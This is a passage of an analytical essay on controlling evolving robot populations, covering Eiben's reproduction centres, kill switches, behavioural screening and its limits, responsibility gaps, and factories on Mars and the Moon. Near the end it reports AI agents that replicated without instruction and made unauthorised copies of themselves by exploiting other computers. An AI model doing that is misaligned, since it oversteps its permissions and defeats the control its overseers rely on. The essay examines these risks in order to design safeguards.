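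As far as published work shows, nobody had built the integrated system by December 2026. The earliest date in the forecast has passed, but the latest is more than four years away. The Autonomous Robot Evolution experiment came closest, with a fabricator and an arena where robots could also learn. It lacked a separate training facility, a population of adults and a construction process that could run unattended.

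Other recent work still follows Golem's order. Sam Kriegman's group at Northwestern University has made "legged metamachines" from spherical modules that each contain a motor, a battery and a computer. Howard (2026), in *This terrifying, AI-designed robot will never stop chasing you*, reports that they can run, right themselves and find new ways to move after losing a limb. These abilities would be useful in mature life, but according to IFLScience's *These robots evolved in an AI simulation*, the metamachines' designs evolved in simulation before anyone built them.

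Research on mating has also stayed in simulation, including at Eiben's university. In *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution via Spatial Mating*, Peterson, Srivastava and Prabhakar (2026) simulated four-legged robots that had to move around to find mates. Peak fitness differed by only 4.9 per cent between robots that mated with nearby robots and those the program paired at random, and the difference may be due to chance. When survival depended on energy, populations tended to either die out or grow explosively, depending on the number of zones in the environment.

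Given this, the 2017 view that the obstacles are mainly practical seems somewhat optimistic. More printers and a larger arena would not by themselves keep a population stable. At ten new robots a week, a physical population could easily die out, though it could hardly grow out of control.

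## Who controls reproduction: the ethical argument

Eiben wanted a way to stop robot evolution before anyone had built a factory for evolving robots. In 2012, *Embodied Artificial Evolution* described "runaway evolution", in which a population of evolving machines or artificial cells grows uncontrollably and perhaps acquires features that nobody wanted. Researchers could keep such experiments in sealed laboratories, as they do with dangerous germs, but that would rule out robot companions, medical nanorobots and other uses among people or inside their bodies. For these, Eiben and his two co-authors called for a kill switch, like the genes synthetic biologists were already developing to make engineered cells destroy themselves. Evolution might find a way around the switch, which they called the "Jurassic Park problem", after the story in which dinosaurs breed even though scientists have made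 them unable to. They also wanted a "freeze switch", which would end evolution once the robots had the right properties but leave them running.

In the 2013 framework, Eiben and colleagues presented a birth clinic, self-sacrifice and eggs as feasible ways to reproduce, but did not discuss safety. Eiben traces the idea of controllable reproduction to the 2015 EvoSphere paper. In 2017 Jelisavcic and colleagues, including Eiben, wanted to avoid self-assembly, eggs and robot pregnancy, and to build every robot in one production centre with a kill switch. By 2021 Eiben rejected all forms of distributed reproduction, including the self-assembling modules of the Symbrion line of research, which had supplied the hardware for the 2013 paper.

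Eiben describes the central facility as a deliberate choice, made for ethical and safety reasons as well as practical ones. By then, though, it was also the easier option, since self-assembly had had limited success and printers and robot arms were improving. He has not yet had to give up a working alternative because it was dangerous.

The facility's main advantage is that it prevents exponential growth. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) discusses a plan for self-replicating machines on the Moon. Each machine would build two more per generation, giving about two million after 13 generations. A single factory making ten robots a week would need more than 3,000 years to build that many.

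### Who chooses and who builds

People can control a robot factory without running it or choosing which robots become parents. Eiben sorts evolving robot systems into four types, according to whether people help with selection and whether they help with reproduction.

| | People help to select | Selection without human help |
|---|---|---|
| **People help to build** | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| **Construction without human help** | Type 3 | Type 4 |

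Type 1 resembles animal breeding. To design a robot for inspecting rainforests, people might set up a garden as a mock forest, steer evolution there and stop when a robot performed well. A factory could then make many copies of it. Type 4 is for places such as the seafloor, cave systems and other planets, where robots would keep adapting to new conditions without direct human oversight and evolution would have no planned end. The Robot Baby Project fits Type 2, because the robots agreed to mate and people assembled their child.

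The types show who does the work of reproduction, but not who can stop it. In some of Brodbeck's experiments, a program chose the parents and a robot arm built the robots without help. Read strictly, the table puts these experiments in Type 4, but anyone in the laboratory could have unplugged the arm. In a Type 3 system, people might choose every pair of parents and still have little control if robots could build offspring anywhere. The 2017 design lets robots choose their mates, but they have to send their genotypes to a production centre that people can close.

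### Designing the system that designs the robots

Engineers usually design a robot, test it and build copies. In what Eiben calls second-order engineering, they design an evolutionary system that produces the robots' designs, so no one decides what a particular robot will be like.

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, give two reasons why this weakens control over the result. Evolution produces many variants, most of them failures, so an automated factory would build many arbitrary robots, some of which might be harmful. Major innovations also tend to come from old features that take on new functions, as feathers probably did when they became useful for flight, and such changes are very hard to predict. Eiben wrote the paper with the ecologist Jacintha Ellers, the philosopher Sven Nyholm and Gerben Meynen, who works in philosophy and law. They want ethical requirements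 turned into design rules for the evolutionary system, and describe three risks those rules should address.

Multiplication is the risk that robots reproduce too fast and use up space, energy or materials. Locusts pose a similar risk, since they do little damage individually but can strip the crops from a large area in a swarm.

Maladaptation is the risk that robots become good at their task in ways that harm people. Robots that need stone might take houses apart, and robots that need rubber might cut up car tyres. In extreme cases they could hurt people who got in their way. Selection favours robots that do the task well, so a harmful side effect counts against a robot only if someone has included it in the selection criteria.

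Domination is the least violent of the risks. Robots might become smarter, stronger or emotionally steadier than people and start making decisions for them, much as parents decide where a child may go. Even kind robots could reduce human autonomy this way, and it could happen gradually, with no obvious moment to use a kill switch.

*Instrumental succession* (2026), which concerns the gradual transfer of agency to AI, warns against expecting AI to behave like living things, because natural selection shaped human goals around reproduction, while engineers made AI. That difference would be smaller for an evolving robot population, especially under the implicit selection that Eiben favoured in 2013.

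Eiben and colleagues argue that robots could be dangerous with only animal-level intelligence, because they have bodies and could cooperate in large numbers, as ants and wasps do. They contrast this with superintelligence, which they say many people find implausible or too distant to worry about. That was a reasonable description of opinion in 2021, but AI has since advanced so quickly that its developers and governments treat superintelligence as a practical concern. The argument about bodies and numbers still holds, but the assumption of limited intelligence looks dated, since a robot with an evolved body could also run a capable AI model that people had trained elsewhere.

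### Safeguards at each stage of life

The paper's general aim is meaningful human control, which can be indirect. People may be unable to steer each robot, but they can still set limits on the process and take responsibility for it. Eiben and colleagues propose three ways to do so.

The first safeguard is a reproduction centre, where people can count the robots, limit the number built per day, test newborns and shut down construction. The second is a prediction system, or "crystal ball" (a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom), which would use detailed records of the robots to simulate where evolution is heading. They admit that accurate prediction is not possible now and may never be fully possible, but point out that forecasts of weather and epidemics are useful without being exact. The last safeguard, also from Bostrom, is to give robots suitable values, such as no wish to reproduce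 outside the centre. They expect any fixed set of safeguards to become inadequate as the robots evolve, so people would have to keep revising it.

The paper cites the Triangle of Life only to support the reproduction centre, which is a little odd because the 2013 framework also allowed eggs. But the paper's other proposals can be matched to the stages of the Triangle too.

People or software could inspect a new genotype before morphogenesis and delete it if it failed a safety test. RoboFab already checks genotypes, but not for safety. Intervening at this stage would waste the least, because nobody has built the robot yet. It is also the stage when they would know least about the robot, because a safety check would have to predict its behaviour, which will change when it learns.

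The centre could screen each robot at the end of infancy, before release. Eiben's proposed examination measures skill, so it would need a second part to test for dangerous behaviour and check that mutation had not changed the intended values.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the ethics paper, but a 2026 debate about evolvable AI (AI systems that could replicate with inherited variation) exposes a weakness in this kind of screening. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish evolution under human "breeding" from uncontrolled evolution in an "ecosystem". They argue that even breeding can go wrong, because as systems become more complex, breeders have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can easily miss rare catastrophic failures.

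If a robot does nothing dangerous in 300 trials, its true rate of dangerous acts could still be about 1 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the usual 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 trials, or 24 days at Eiben's 70 seconds per trial. A car maker can spread the cost of such tests over a production run, but in an evolving population each new robot is a new design and needs its own tests.

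In mature life, the main safeguard is monitoring. People can log a robot's actions, messages and sensor readings in far more detail than they could for an animal. Eiben and colleagues suggest a compulsory data recorder, like an aeroplane's flight recorder. However, closing the reproduction centre would not stop a dangerous adult because, as Ellery and Eiben note, existing robots would continue to operate. This kill switch works well against multiplication but only limits the number of maladapted robots, so each robot would also need an off switch.

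### Who is responsible for an evolved robot

A responsibility gap exists when something could cause serious harm and someone ought to be responsible, but no one is the obvious candidate. The gap also matters before an accident, because someone has to take precautions. Suppose a tenth-generation robot cuts up a car's tyres. Its designers wrote the genetic code and the mutation rules, but chance and selection produced the robot. Eiben and colleagues think it is unclear how far the designers are responsible for effects that appear after several generations.

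Eiben and colleagues apply a test called "track and trace", by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. Tracking requires the system to behave in line with human interests. Tracing requires its behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who understands both how the process works and its moral significance. They add that people should be able to monitor the process as it develops, as they can follow a parcel.

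Eiben and colleagues think the reproduction centre and the prediction system largely satisfy the tracking condition. This seems generous, since they also say that no adequate prediction system exists. Without one, people would often discover only after the harm was visible that robots had stopped serving human interests. Eiben and colleagues consider the tracing condition unmet because nobody yet understands or controls robot evolution well enough. They hope experiments with evolving robots will improve this understanding, so some of the knowledge needed for responsible use would come from running the system.

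A complete family tree would help, because it could show which parents and mutations led to the robot that cut the tyres. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, similarly propose requiring developers of powerful AI agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and modified models, and to run shutdown tests planned in advance. But a family tree shows where a trait came from, not necessarily why it led to harm. It may be more practical to make a named person responsible for each decision to keep the factory running. That person could not foresee every robot, but could reasonably be blamed for continuing without adequate tests.

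### Whether a kill switch would kill

Eiben and colleagues also ask whether people might have duties towards evolving robots. They suggest that people might come to see such robots as a form of life because the robots would reproduce, which biologists often treat as a mark of life, and because they would be products of evolution as well as of human design. If this view became general, people might feel obligations to the robot species like those they feel towards whales or dogs. Some might then object to the kill switch, and their objections would reduce human control.

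Closing the reproduction centre destroys no robot, although the species would die out as its members broke down. Switching off the adults is closer to killing, if robots can be killed at all. A possible compromise, based on the freeze switch from 2012, is for the factory to replace broken robots with exact copies, which would stop evolution but preserve the population.

The two reasons also seem too weak to establish duties to individual robots. Mules are almost always sterile, but it is still wrong to hurt one, mainly because a mule can suffer. Viruses replicate and evolve, but few people think this gives them rights. The paper mostly describes how people might feel about robots, and those feelings could affect policy whether or not they were justified.

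Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist whose work Eiben and colleagues cite, opposes giving machines moral status. She argues that societies decide this status rather than discover it, because people design both the machines and the ethical systems. People could build machines to which they owed duties, but she thinks they should not. Second-order engineering makes this advice harder to follow. If nobody designs the individual robot, nobody can promise that its descendants will never become able to suffer, and the only sure way to avoid such duties may be never to let robots reproduce.

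*Consider the Xenobot* questions theories of moral status that ignore artefacts. It presents xenobots, tiny machines already built from living frog cells, as meeting many of the criteria environmental ethicists have proposed for moral consideration. Because xenobots are made of living cells, the example applies less to robots made of plastic, motors and circuit boards.

### A factory on another planet

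Eiben's main example of a Type 4 system is a mission to make another planet habitable. The factory there might get its raw materials from the planet's soil and atmosphere. Nitschke and Eiben recommend central reproduction as a kill switch and in the same chapter propose dropping automated factories into remote and hostile places. A factory on Mars would still centralize reproduction, but people would have much less control over it than over one in Bristol.

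Knowing when to send a stop signal to Mars would be harder than getting it there in time, because people on Earth would have to recognise a harmful trend from the data they received. A radio signal takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, while RoboFab needs more than four hours to build a robot. If a fault kept the factory running, nobody could go there and cut the power. A factory that stopped unless Earth regularly renewed its permission to build would be safer, but then a broken antenna could end the colony.

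Ellery and Eiben considered a similar problem for the Moon and proposed controlling the machines' supplies. The machines would need salt from Earth, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, and without it they could not make parts such as motor magnets. A second control would cut off metals from asteroid ore at the lunar south pole. Withholding salt works even if a machine ignores commands, but Ellery and Eiben say it would not work on Mars. A factory that uses local materials also leaves Earth with little to withhold, except perhaps processors. If the factory can't make its own processors, the number in stock sets a firm limit on how many robots it can build.

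Ellery and Eiben also rejected full centralisation for the lunar machines as impractical, because it would remove most of the benefit of self-replication. They proposed instead to suppress evolution with error-correcting codes that detect and repair mistakes when a machine copies its genetic information. The lunar machines would therefore hardly evolve as they multiplied. Robots in an EvoSphere would evolve, but they could not multiply freely. The kind of planetary colony Eiben wants has to evolve, so its safety depends much more on the factory.

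Relying on one factory creates a conflict between safety and survival, because a single breakdown could end the colony. Eiben accepts a small number of factories as long as people can shut down each one. Mission planners would have good reasons to add more, and eventually to let the robots repair or build them, but each step would make the kill switch less reliable. Ellery and Eiben doubted that people could fully control learning and evolution in such machines, and considered partial control more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control.

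Nitschke and Eiben's factory would reduce one of these dangers. It would test each generation, then retire it and recycle its parts, so few old robots would remain if the factory closed. But the robots would not have the long mature life described in the Triangle, in which parents and children live side by side.

Even a reliable switch would stop only the evolution of bodies. In Bredeche's experiment, useful controllers spread from robot to robot without any new bodies. A colony that shared controllers like this could keep evolving its behaviour after the factory had closed. Ellery and Eiben's lunar machines would have fixed neural networks and could receive messages but not send them to one another. In the Triangle, a designer could fix the controllers after the examination, but that would end the learning that Eiben expects to continue in adulthood.

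Software can replicate without a factory. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) examined AI agents in realistic working conditions and found that the risk of self-replication was widespread but depended strongly on the situation, so models that were equally able to copy themselves could pose very different risks. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already replicated without explicit instructions, and have made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this is not yet a result of evolution, but say that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. By their account, their critic Boudry agrees that such evolution would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. They reply that with so much at stake, regulators should not wait for certainty.

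Rana and Singh want regulators to ask about any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would look for replication, inherited changes, sources of variation, selection pressure and access to the outside world, including through robots. Evolving robots are meant to have all five, but construction still limits them.
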